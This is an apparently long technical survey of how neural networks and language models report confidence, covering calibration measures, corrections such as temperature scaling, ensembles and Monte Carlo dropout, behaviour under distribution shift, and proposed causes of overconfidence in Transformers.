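For the 1,000 predictions above, scored only as right or wrong, the result is 0.136 − 0.015 + 0.005 = 0.126. The first term, uncertainty, depends only on the overall accuracy. The second, resolution, is high when predictions at some confidence levels are much more accurate than at others. The third, reliability, is the average squared calibration gap.

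### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier trained on animals and vehicles should have low confidence when it receives a picture of a house number. No answer it can give is correct, so the measures above do not apply. Testers mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs and check whether an uncertainty score, such as the entropy of the predicted probabilities, separates them. They usually summarize the result with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a random unfamiliar input has a higher score than a random familiar one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. If two unfamiliar inputs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two familiar ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the unfamiliar input scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

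AUROC can measure how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones, or familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. In both cases it depends only on the order of the scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that raising all of a model's confidences by the same amount leaves its AUROC unchanged, so the measure does not detect overconfidence. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) found no correlation between AUROC on unfamiliar images and ECE among networks of widely different accuracy.

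### How the measures mislead

A useless model can have an ECE of zero, like the weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of a dry day every morning. A classifier that always predicts the frequency of each class can also have an ECE of zero. Chen and Li (2023), in *Calibrating Transformers via Sparse Gaussian Processes*, point this out because the method with the lowest calibration errors in most of their tests also fitted the data badly. Proper scores penalize such uninformative predictions. Giving all 1,000 predictions in the earlier example a confidence of 0.838, the overall accuracy, reduces the ECE from 0.065 to 0 but worsens the Brier score from 0.126 to 0.136.

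Wide bins can hide errors that cancel. Suppose half the predictions in a bin have a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85, and the other half have a confidence of 0.91 and are always right. The bin's average confidence is 0.93 and its accuracy is 0.925, so its gap is only 0.005. Putting the two groups in separate bins would give an average gap of 0.095.

Narrow bins have the opposite problem. They overstate calibration error because each bin holds fewer predictions, which makes its accuracy noisier. If a bin holds 25 predictions from a perfectly calibrated model, each with a confidence of 0.8, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.06 between confidence and accuracy. With 2,500 predictions, the average gap is about 0.006. This upward bias is larger for less accurate models, so it can distort comparisons. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found that the number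 of bins determined whether more accurate versions of one type of network appeared better or worse calibrated than less accurate ones. The paper advises looking at accuracy and calibration together, because the choice of bins rarely changed which models no other model beat on both.

Two papers can also report different quantities under the name ECE. Chen and Li computed it over the probabilities of all classes in their conference paper, then recomputed it for the top class only in their updated version. The difference can be large. Suppose a ten-class model always has a confidence of 0.99 and is right 90% of the time, with the remaining probability and the errors spread evenly over the other nine classes. Its top-class ECE is 0.09. The other nine classes have gaps of only 0.01 each, so the average over all ten is 0.018.

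ECE is still useful despite these faults. Tao and colleagues compared calibration measures on thousands of convolutional networks and 11 vision Transformers, and ECE gave much the same ranking as most other measures. But a network's rank on one dataset poorly predicted its rank on another, so a published ECE can't replace a test on the data the model will be used on.

### Which confidence to measure in a language model

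A classifier has one obvious confidence, but a language model has several candidates that can disagree.

For a multiple-choice question, the tester can use the probability of the chosen option's token as the model's confidence, but must decide whether to rescale the options' probabilities to add to 1. If the option letters have a total probability of 0.75 and "B" has 0.45, the model's confidence in "B" is 0.45 without rescaling and 0.60 with it.

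For a longer answer of $L$ tokens, the probability of the exact text is the product of its token probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{L}p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give 0.60, so long answers get low values even when every token is likely. Raising the product to the power $1/L$, where $L$ is the number of tokens, removes the effect of length and gives 0.95, but the result is no longer the probability of the answer. The product also treats "Paris" and "It is Paris" as different answers, though both may be correct.

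Measuring agreement between samples avoids that problem. The tester asks the model the same question 20 times, groups the answers by meaning, and uses the largest group's share as the confidence. If that group has 14 answers, the confidence is 0.70. This estimates how often one fixed model gives a particular answer, not how much other plausible models would agree with it. A model that repeats the same mistake every time gets a confidence of 1.

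The last option is to ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that this stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than the token probabilities of instruction-tuned models, but that it depends on how the prompt is phrased. Users see only the text, so they act on the stated confidence. An ECE can be calculated from any of the four kinds of confidence if someone can mark each answer as right or wrong. Marking is straightforward for a calculation or a program with tests, but much less so for an essay.

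### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number $T$, called the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. For example, a temperature of 2 halves a margin of 4 between two classes, reducing the confidence from 0.98 to 0.88. The tester leaves the network unchanged and picks the temperature with the lowest NLL on held-out data. If every held-out example had a margin of 4 and 88% of the answers were right, the best temperature would be about 2.

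Like any such rescaling, it keeps the classes in the same order, and with two classes it can't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. Finding the temperature took a fraction of a second. A more flexible correction, multiplying the logits by a learned 100-by-100 matrix, raised the ECE to 25.5% because it fitted more than 10,000 parameters to 5,000 images.

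Temperature scaling can also correct underconfidence. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), a Vision Transformer that classified brain scans was slightly underconfident. The average fitted temperature was 0.62, and the ECE fell from 0.066 to 0.020.

The fitted temperature works only for data like the data used to fit it. Suppose a new camera takes blurrier pictures, and answers with a margin of 4 are now right 70% of the time instead of 88%. The correct temperature would be about 4.7, but the model still uses 2, so its confidence in those answers stays at 0.88. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the held-out data and the test data come from the same distribution.

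### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble averages the probabilities predicted by several separately trained networks. Each network starts from different random parameters and usually sees the training examples in a different order. When the networks disagree, the averaged prediction is less confident, as in a Bayesian average.

Suppose that five networks choose between classes A and B. If all five give A a probability of 0.98, so does the ensemble. If three give A 0.98 and two give B 0.98, the ensemble's probability for A is only 0.60, though every member is nearly certain. For $M$ networks, the general rule is

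$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\max_k p_k^{(m)}.$$

The ensemble's confidence can't exceed the average confidence of its members, and the two are equal only when the members share a top answer. Unlike temperature scaling, averaging can therefore lower confidence on one input and leave it unchanged on another.

Averaging the networks' predictions fails to correct overconfidence when all the networks make the same mistake. It can also overcorrect, because it tends to raise accuracy while lowering confidence, so an ensemble of calibrated networks may be underconfident. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, cite earlier work in which ensembles were not necessarily better calibrated than their members.

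The main drawback of an ensemble is that five networks require five training runs, five times the storage and five passes for each answer. Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit of much larger ensembles, but few developers can afford to pretrain a large language model even five times.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout requires training and storing only one network. During training, dropout sets a random selection of a network's activations to zero at each step to reduce overfitting. Software normally switches dropout off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same input many times with different random selections, and averages the probabilities. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) used it on a Vision Transformer with a dropout rate of 0.1 and 30 passes per image.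 Running those 30 passes takes more computation per image than running a five-member ensemble.

Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani gave the method a Bayesian interpretation in 2016. Setting an activation to zero has the same effect as setting all the weights that multiply it to zero, so each mask gives a sample of the network's weights. They treat these samples as draws from an approximate posterior $q(\theta)$, in which each group of weights has its trained values with probability $1-p$ and is zero with probability $p$, where $p$ is the dropout rate. Training with dropout and weight decay then approximately maximizes the evidence lower bound, so it is a form of variational inference.

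Whether this $q$ deserves to be called a posterior is disputed. The main criticism, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), is that the quality of the uncertainty depends strongly on a dropout rate that people choose by hand. A single weight $w$ that multiplies an activation $a$ shows why. Dropout usually divides the surviving activations by $1-p$ to preserve their average, so the variance of the product is

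$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,w^2a^2.$$

With $p=0.1$ and $wa=3$, the standard deviation is 1, and if $w$ is the same, it stays at 1 whether the network trained on a thousand examples or a million. A real posterior normally narrows as data accumulate. Another, more technical objection is that a distribution concentrated on isolated values has an infinite KL divergence from a Gaussian prior, so the derivation has to replace each value with a very narrow Gaussian.

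Concrete dropout addresses part of the first objection by learning the dropout rate during training. The crash-simulation paper used it in 25 layers of a Transformer. Even a sound derivation would not guarantee calibration, because variational inference can fit a poor approximation.

Monte Carlo dropout can do worse than temperature scaling. On the brain scans, averaging 20 passes gave the Vision Transformer an ECE of 0.070, slightly above the 0.066 of a single pass without dropout. The model was already underconfident, and averaging over disagreeing passes tends to reduce confidence further. The paper's results support only temperature scaling, although it concludes that either method restores calibration.

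### What happens when the data change

Ovadia and colleagues tested all three corrections under distribution shift in 2019, before Transformers were common in image classification. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths, to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. They also tested a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, replacing some of its input categories with random ones. The table gives the median ECE over the shifted datasets and, for the images, the upper quartile. Each ensemble had ten networks.

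| Correction | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Ad clicks, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 |

Temperature scaling helped on the images, though much less when they were strongly distorted, and it made the advertising model worse. Ensembles held up best on the images. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than ordinary ones under medium or strong shift, so the ensembles' advantage did not come simply from having more parameters.

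The same study included variational inference over the weights. It did best on shifted images of handwritten digits, although it had the lowest accuracy on the unshifted ones. It was hard to train on larger problems, and its median ECE on the advertising data was 0.254. Restricting variational inference to the last layer gave an ECE of 0.106 on ImageNet, which was no better than applying no correction.

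Later tests on Transformers cover the three corrections unevenly. Chen and Li tested Monte Carlo dropout on Vision Transformers with distorted CIFAR images and found that their own method was better calibrated. They left temperature scaling out of the tests on shifted data because, they argued, it is designed for unshifted data. Those tests therefore do not show whether their method beats temperature scaling, the correction that takes the least compute. The larger studies by Roschewitz and colleagues and by Lehmann and colleagues did not test Monte Carlo dropout.

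Roschewitz and colleagues tested calibration under real shifts in the data, such as new hospital scanners, different tissue stains and photographs from other places, instead of artificial distortions. They trained 420 image classifiers, including Vision Transformers and models fine-tuned from large pretrained networks. Ensembles of three were better calibrated under shift than their members, whichever correction the researchers applied to the logits.

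Scaling each network's temperature before averaging gave a lower ECE on the shifted data than scaling the averaged prediction. On unshifted data, scaling after averaging was better for five of the eight datasets. This is probably because averaging networks that are already calibrated makes the ensemble somewhat underconfident, which hurts calibration on unshifted data but offsets some of the overconfidence that a shift causes.

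For single models, Roschewitz and colleagues found an improvement that takes less compute. They added unrelated pictures of textures to the data used to fit the temperature, about one for every ten ordinary images. This improved calibration under shift, even for medical scans that look nothing like the textures, but often worsened it on unshifted data. In ensembles, the extra pictures often worsened calibration on both shifted and unshifted data.

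In 2026, Lehmann and colleagues found much weaker benefits on satellite images. They tested 16 image encoders, many of them Transformers, and trained only a small classifier on top of each. Moderately heavy artificial cloud reduced the average accuracy from 0.84 to 0.34. Under that cloud, applying a temperature fitted on clear images raised the average ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for general-purpose encoders.

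Ensembles helped somewhat under the same cloud but left large errors. For one encoder, Prithvi, an ensemble reduced the ECE by 0.026 under moderately heavy cloud but increased it by 0.027 under the heaviest. This was a weak test of deep ensembles because the five members shared one frozen encoder and differed only in their linear classifiers. Training such a classifier has essentially one best solution, so the members could differ only slightly. Five separately trained Transformers might do better.

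Calibration on clear images did not predict which encoders would stay calibrated under cloud. The encoders' ECE on clear images had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with their ECE under moderately heavy cloud. By contrast, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found that the model families with the best calibration on ordinary ImageNet images also tended to have the best calibration on shifted ones. The studies used different images and trained different proportions of each network, so it isn't safe to assume either result will hold for a new application.

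The satellite models' confidence also became less useful for deferral. On clear images, the predictions left after setting aside the least confident 10% were more accurate than the full set. As the distortion increased, that gain shrank to zero, and for some encoders the remaining predictions were slightly less accurate than the full set.

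## Finding the cause: model size, training loss and attention layers

Corrections fitted to a network's outputs tend to fail when the data change, as the tests on distorted and cloudy images showed. Knowing why a network is overconfident helps predict where its confidence will be unreliable and choose which part of the network to change. The usual explanation is that a network large enough to fit every training example becomes too sure of its answers on new ones. Experiments support this for networks trained on small datasets, but many large pretrained image models are well calibrated, and some are underconfident.

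### Experiments on size and regularization

Guo and colleagues changed one property of an image classifier at a time and measured the ECE. Their networks were convolutional, so they scanned an image with small learned filters and used no attention. Most were ResNets, in which each block of layers adds its input to its output.

| Change | Network | ECE | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| More layers | ResNet with 64 filters per layer | Rose substantially | Tended to fall |
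| More filters per layer | 14-layer ResNet | Rose substantially | Tended to fall |
| Batch normalization added | 6-layer convolutional network | Rose | Fell slightly |
| More weight decay | 110-layer ResNet | Fell | Fell, then rose |

Batch normalization rescales the activations inside a network to a standard mean and variance, which makes deep networks easier to train. Guo and colleagues found that networks trained with it tended to be worse calibrated, at both high and low learning rates, but they could not say exactly how it affects the final probabilities.

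In the weight decay experiment, calibration kept improving as the penalty rose well past the level that gave the best accuracy, so a developer who tunes weight decay for accuracy will usually set it too low for calibration. The best ImageNet models of 2015 used about a tenth of the weight decay of earlier models.

Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim causality. They tested only one or two networks for each property, and even their smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.

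### Why confidence keeps rising after accuracy stops

The training loss offers a mechanism. Most classifiers minimize cross-entropy, which is the NLL on the training examples. With two classes, an example that the network classifies correctly with margin $m$ adds $\log(1+e^{-m})$ to the loss. This gets smaller as $m$ grows but never reaches zero. Its slope is

$$\frac{d}{dm}\log(1+e^{-m}) = -(1-\sigma(m)),$$

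so the pressure to widen the margin is equal to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong class. It weakens as confidence rises, but it doesn't stop.

Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can reduce the loss further just by enlarging its logits. Doubling the weights and biases of the last layer, for example, doubles every margin and changes no answers. Suppose that a network gives every input a margin of the same size, gets all of its training examples right, and gets 90% of new inputs right:

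| Margin | Confidence | Training loss | Loss on new inputs | Accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.418 | 90% |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.800 | 90% |

The network is calibrated at a margin of 2.2. Further training lowers the training loss by increasing the margin, which makes the network overconfident. Weight decay counteracts this growth because larger logits usually require larger weights, and at some point increasing the margin adds more to the penalty than it takes off the training loss.

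The training curves of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 fit this account. After Guo and colleagues cut the learning rate at epoch 250, the NLL on test images fell and then climbed for the rest of training, while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. Stopping when the NLL was lowest would have given better probabilities but more wrong answers.

This argument does not depend on convolution. Ye and colleagues make the same point about Transformers, whose training loss also falls when the logits grow without changing direction. Model size matters because the argument requires a network that can fit nearly all of its training data.

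### Overconfidence in a small, correct model

A model can be overconfident even if it cannot memorize its data. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, proved this for logistic regression, which is a single linear layer followed by $\sigma$. They assume that the model has the correct form, so each label is 1 with probability $\sigma(w_\star^\top x)$ for some true weight vector $w_\star$. The model has $d$ weights and learns from $n$ examples, where $n$ is much larger than $d$. At every confidence above 0.5, its answers are still right less often than the confidence implies, by an amount roughly proportional to $d/n$.

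The reason is that the fitted weights $\hat w$ differ from the true ones in both length and direction. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors and $Z$ is a standard normal variable, answers with confidence $p$ are right with frequency

$$\mathbb{E}_Z\!\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|w_\star\|}{\|\hat w\|}\cos\theta\;\sigma^{-1}(p)+\sin\theta\,\|w_\star\|\,Z\right)\right].$$

Suppose the true vector has length 2, the fitted one has length 2.2, and $\cos\theta$ is 0.95. A confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a fitted margin of 2.2. The true margins of such inputs average only 1.9, which alone would give a frequency of 0.87. They also vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.62, and because $\sigma$ flattens toward the top, this variation lowers the frequency to about 0.85. The variation comes from not knowing the right direction, which is epistemic uncertainty, and a Bayesian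 average over plausible weights is designed to include it.

The proof assumes that the inputs are Gaussian, that there is no weight decay or other regularization, and that $n$ and $d$ grow together in a fixed ratio. According to classical theory, if $d$ stays fixed while $n$ grows, the error is about equally likely to be positive or negative. Bai and colleagues note that regularization generally reduces the overconfidence in their model.

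Their simulations suggest that the result holds outside the limit. Logistic regression with 100 weights was overconfident on anywhere from 400 to 10,000 examples, and fewer examples made it more overconfident. A version with five classes was also overconfident on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. It was still overconfident when the researchers replaced the labels with random draws from a fitted logistic model, which removed any mismatch between the model and the data.

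Even in this setting, a model can be underconfident. Bai and colleagues showed this by replacing $\sigma$ with a function that curves upward just above zero, though the underconfidence appeared only at confidences between 0.50 and 0.51. Size is still part of the explanation, because the error in the theorem depends on the number of parameters per example. The theorem shows that overconfidence can grow gradually with that ratio, well before a model can memorize its data.

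### Confidence far from the training data

More training examples of the usual kind may not help with an input unlike any of them. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each.

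Take an input $x$ and move it away from the origin by multiplying it by a growing number $\alpha$. Because there are finitely many regions, the path eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on each logit has the form

$$f_k(\alpha x)=\alpha\,v_k^\top x+a_k,$$

with fixed $v_k$ and $a_k$. The class with the steepest slope pulls ahead of the others at a constant rate, and its probability tends to 1. If the gap between two classes grows by 0.2 for each unit of $\alpha$, and the constants cancel, the confidence is 0.88 at $\alpha=10$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha=50$. Temperature scaling can't prevent this. A temperature of 5 only means that the network reaches the same confidence five times farther out.

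The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical slopes in the region where the path ends. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak. The theorem also requires unbounded inputs, which is a more important limit. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the result doesn't apply directly to images, although the same technique can produce images that the network classifies with high confidence. To reduce confidence on such inputs, the researchers added noise images to the training data and penalized confident answers to them.

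Another reason the theorem doesn't cover transformers is that they usually contain GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector to a standard mean and variance. A Vision Transformer normalizes its final vector just before the output layer, so its logits have an upper limit however extreme the input is. That limit can still be high enough to allow a confidence of 0.9999, so normalization doesn't guarantee low confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

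### Large pretrained image models

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) compared 180 image models from 16 families and did not find that the largest were the worst calibrated, as would be expected if size alone caused overconfidence. Vision Transformers were among the best calibrated, as were MLP-Mixers, which use neither attention nor convolution. Both also lost calibration more slowly than the other families as image distortion increased.

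Within a model family, size had a small effect on calibration. On ordinary ImageNet images, larger models usually made fewer errors but had slightly higher calibration error. Under distribution shift, larger models were better calibrated in most families. The choice of family mattered more. At any given accuracy, Vision Transformers were better calibrated than BiT models, which are large pretrained ResNets, and changing the size of a BiT model did not close the gap.

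The amount of pretraining data did not explain the gap either. The study compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. For a small version, the ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. For a larger one it was 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236, with no steady trend. These figures are limited evidence about overconfidence, because temperature scaling had already removed any average excess of confidence. They mainly show that more pretraining data did not consistently reduce the remaining error.

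The study also varied the number of pretraining images and the number of training steps separately. More images at the same number of steps had no significant effect on calibration. More steps made the models more accurate but worse calibrated, as expected if logits grow under cross-entropy. The researchers suspected that architecture explained the rest but did not isolate which part of it was responsible.

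In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three newer models with three older ones on ImageNet and found that the newer ones were underconfident. These were ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and two Transformers, BEiT and EVA. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the pictures correctly but had an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older Vision Transformer. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer. The Vision Transformers for brain scans and traffic signs described earlier were also slightly underconfident.

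A shift in the data usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, so it can improve the calibration of a model that starts out underconfident. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of similar pictures, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. A temperature fitted on ordinary images can therefore make calibration worse on shifted data, because it raises an underconfident model's confidence and the shift then raises it further relative to accuracy. For EVA, temperature scaling increased the ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest level of distortion and by 0.034 at the highest.

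Hekler and colleagues did not test why the newer models are underconfident, but they list architecture, pretraining data, data augmentation and regularization among the possible causes. Label smoothing, a common form of regularization, could have this effect. It trains a network toward a target such as 0.9 for the correct class instead of 1. With two classes, the loss is then lowest when the logits differ by 2.2, and a larger difference raises it. A network that learns to predict with 90% confidence but is right 95% of the time would be underconfident.

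The good results on ImageNet did not extend to medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four of the pretrained models on breast ultrasounds, skin photographs, retinal scans and chest X-rays, using datasets of 780 to about 109,000 images. The convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the Transformers, ViT and BEiT, on all four types of image. When the researchers distorted the skin images, calibration error rose along with classification error for every model. ConvNeXt and BEiT no longer showed the unusual behavior they had shown on ImageNet, which suggests that this behavior came more from their training than from their design.

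### Reconciling the results

Two kinds of experiment have produced the conflicting evidence. Guo and colleagues trained networks from scratch on small datasets, which the networks could fit almost perfectly. The later studies mostly used models that had learned from millions of images before fine-tuning. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, explain the difference by comparing a network's behavior on its training data with its behavior on new data. The calibration error on test data satisfies

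$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{test}} \le \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{train}} + \left|\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{test}}-\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{train}}\right|.$$

In the experiments, networks trained with cross-entropy were almost perfectly calibrated on their training data at every stage of training. The difference between their calibration errors on training data and new data was never larger than the difference between their classification error rates on the same data. If both patterns hold, a network that classifies new data nearly as well as its training data must also be well calibrated on new data.

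The clearest test trained one small Vision Transformer design to tell cars from trucks in synthetic images and varied only the supply of training data. One model trained repeatedly on the same 10,000 images. After about 600 steps it still made many errors but was well calibrated. By about 1,000 steps it was becoming overconfident, with a confidence of at least 0.9 in most of its answers. By about 4,000 steps it fitted the training images almost perfectly, and its ECE on test images was close to its error rate. Another model trained on new images throughout, and its ECE stayed at about 0.05 or below.

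The first model's error rates explain its end state. A network that is right on every training example with confidence near 1 is calibrated on those examples. If it is just as confident on new images but wrong on 8% of them, its ECE on the new images is about 0.08, the difference between its training and test error rates.

The same reasoning fits the older results. A ResNet that classifies almost all of its CIFAR-100 training images correctly but gets 27% of the test images wrong could have an ECE as high as 0.27. The one that Guo and colleagues corrected had an ECE of 0.165 before temperature scaling. Weight decay, smaller networks and more data all tend to narrow the gap between training and test error. Size therefore matters mainly in relation to the amount of data and the length of training, as in the theorem about logistic regression.

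Carrell and colleagues present both patterns as observations and say that neither is universal. They trained their models without data augmentation, mostly on a two-class task. Underconfident models such as ConvNeXt may well break the first pattern, because label smoothing and heavy augmentation can leave a model miscalibrated on its own training data. The account also only partly explains the BiT results, since more pretraining data made those models more accurate without consistently improving their calibration. One possible reason is that all of them were then fine-tuned on the same ImageNet pictures, and fine-tuning sets the final size of the logits.

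### Is attention itself a cause?

None of the causes so far is specific to Transformers. Ye and colleagues propose one that is. They argue that dot-product attention makes Transformers overconfident because it has no Lipschitz bound. A function $f$ is Lipschitz if there is a number $L$ such that

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\| \le L\,\|x-x'\| \quad \text{for all inputs } x \text{ and } x'.$$

Moving the input by some distance then never moves the output by more than $L$ times that distance. Ye and colleagues also want a lower bound on this movement, so that meaningfully different inputs stay apart inside the network. Without one, an unfamiliar input could end up with nearly the same internal vector as a familiar one, and the output layer would give both about the same confidence.

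Ye and colleagues rely on a 2021 proof by Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih that dot-product attention is not Lipschitz. A small example shows why. Let three tokens be the single numbers 0, $c$ and $-c$, and let each token serve as its own query, key and value. The first token has a score of 0 with every token, so its attention weights are equal and its output is 0. The rate at which this output changes as the first token moves is

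$$\frac{2c^2}{3}+\frac{1}{3},$$

where $2c^2/3$ is the variance of the three tokens. The rate is 1 when $c=1$ and about 6,667 when $c=100$, so no single $L$ covers every input. With $c=100$, moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to about 57.

Attention doesn't preserve distances either, because it averages values. With equal attention weights, values of 1 and 3 produce the same output as values of 2 and 2. A Transformer layer adds its input back to the attention output, which can keep such inputs apart but doesn't guarantee it.

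LRFormer, the model that Ye and colleagues designed to avoid these problems, computes the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ from a distance instead of a dot product:

$$s_{ij} = -\,\frac{\alpha\,\|q_i-k_j\|^2}{\|Q\|_F\;\max_l\|x_l\|}.$$

Here $q_i$ is the query, $k_j$ is the key, $\|Q\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries in the queries, the last factor is the length of the longest token vector, and $\alpha$ is a constant the designer chooses. Closer pairs get higher scores, and the denominator cancels the scale of the tokens, because doubling every token quadruples both the numerator and the denominator. In the three-token example, the scores no longer depend on $c$, and moving the first token by 0.01 now moves its output by only about 0.01.

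The paper's bound on the new attention weights has the size of the whole input in its denominator, so it is a fixed number only if the token vectors can't shrink toward zero. It is also an upper bound, so it limits sensitivity but doesn't ensure that different inputs stay apart.

The fairest test changed only the attention formula and compared models at about 85% accuracy on CIFAR-100:

| Attention | ECE | NLL |
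|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.066 | 0.580 |
| Distance without LRFormer's scaling | 0.048 | 0.582 |
| Scaled cosine similarity | 0.028 | 0.626 |
| LRFormer | 0.018 | 0.538 |

LRFormer was best on both measures, but the other results weaken the proposed explanation. Ye and colleagues describe all three alternatives as Lipschitz, yet their calibration errors differ widely, and two did not improve the NLL. The comparison also omits temperature scaling, which might have removed much of the dot-product model's error in less than a second.

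On a smaller six-layer Transformer, LRFormer reduced the NLL on CIFAR-100 from 1.79 to 1.40, compared with 1.54 for SNGP, a method that puts a Gaussian process in the last layer. LRFormer was also somewhat better at separating CIFAR-100 images from photographs of house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.84 against 0.78 for the ordinary Transformer and 0.81 for SNGP. The paper's more prominent comparisons, including one with a ten-network ensemble, take the other methods' results from earlier papers that used different networks, so they can't isolate the effect of the change to attention.

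The choice of attention formula affected calibration in these tests, but a missing Lipschitz bound is a poor explanation for overconfidence in general. The Vision Transformers in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* were well calibrated even though they used ordinary dot-product attention, which lacks such a bound. They also kept their calibration better than most other models under distribution shift, where the theory predicts the most trouble. Layer normalization limits the length of the vectors that enter each attention layer, so the extreme sensitivity in the example may never occur in practice.

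Networks with a Lipschitz bound can also be overconfident, which is just as damaging to the theory. A ReLU network always has such a bound because it is made of finitely many linear pieces, yet Hein and colleagues proved that its confidence tends to 1 far from the data. The bound limits how fast the logits can change, but it doesn't make the model's confidence match its accuracy.

In the medical results, Transformers were both worse calibrated and less accurate than convolutional networks. A larger gap between training and test error could explain both findings, so the results do not necessarily support Ye and colleagues.

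### Tracing confidence to single attention heads

Other researchers have looked for particular attention heads that raise or lower confidence. In the most detailed case, *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines L10H7, a head in GPT-2 Small that mostly lowers confidence. This language model has 12 layers of 12 heads each. Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" as the next word because it has already appeared. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

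To measure how much of the head's effect this explains, the researchers removed everything the head does except suppress words the model was about to copy. They compared the model's predictions with those of a version that replaced the head's whole direct effect with its average. The reduced head preserved 76.9% of the original effect across a large sample of web text. For 84.7% of the words in the vocabulary, when the head attended to the word, that word was among the ten it suppressed most.

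Most attention heads in GPT-2 Small concentrate probability on fewer words and increase the model's overconfidence. L10H7 spreads probability out and reduces overconfidence, more noticeably than any other head. McDougall and colleagues write in one sentence that removing this head makes the model underconfident, but the measurements beside that sentence contradict it. They leave open whether the head formed to correct overconfidence or to stop crude copying, with better calibration as a side effect. They found the same behavior in GPT-2 Medium and a weaker form in another family of models.

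*Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried to improve calibration by switching off attention heads. Its method, CoCHI, uses a small sample of questions, typically fewer than 50. It sorts the model's answers into groups by whether they are right and whether their confidence is at least 0.5. It then multiplies each head's output by an adjustable gate between 0 and 1 and runs two searches for gate settings that let the model keep giving its own answers. One search favors closed gates and the other favors open ones. A head whose gate stays at least half open in both searches counts as supporting that group of answers.

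CoCHI collects the heads that support confident wrong answers and those that do not support confident right ones. It ranks them by their gate values and switches off the top six to eight for every later question. The researchers tested it on three language models with five sets of multiple-choice questions. The table gives the average ECE on MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and on MedMCQA, which comes from medical entrance exams.

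| Model | MMLU, temperature scaling | MMLU, CoCHI | MedMCQA, temperature scaling | MedMCQA, CoCHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.066 | 0.060 | 0.056 | 0.038 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.057 | 0.049 | 0.056 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.090 | 0.085 | 0.060 | 0.038 |

The improvements are consistent but small, and some are within the variation between runs. For Gemma on MedMCQA, the standard deviation was 0.026 for both methods, larger than the difference between them. Accuracy changed little on average. CoCHI took 70 seconds to set up, compared with half a second for temperature scaling, and adds no computation afterward.

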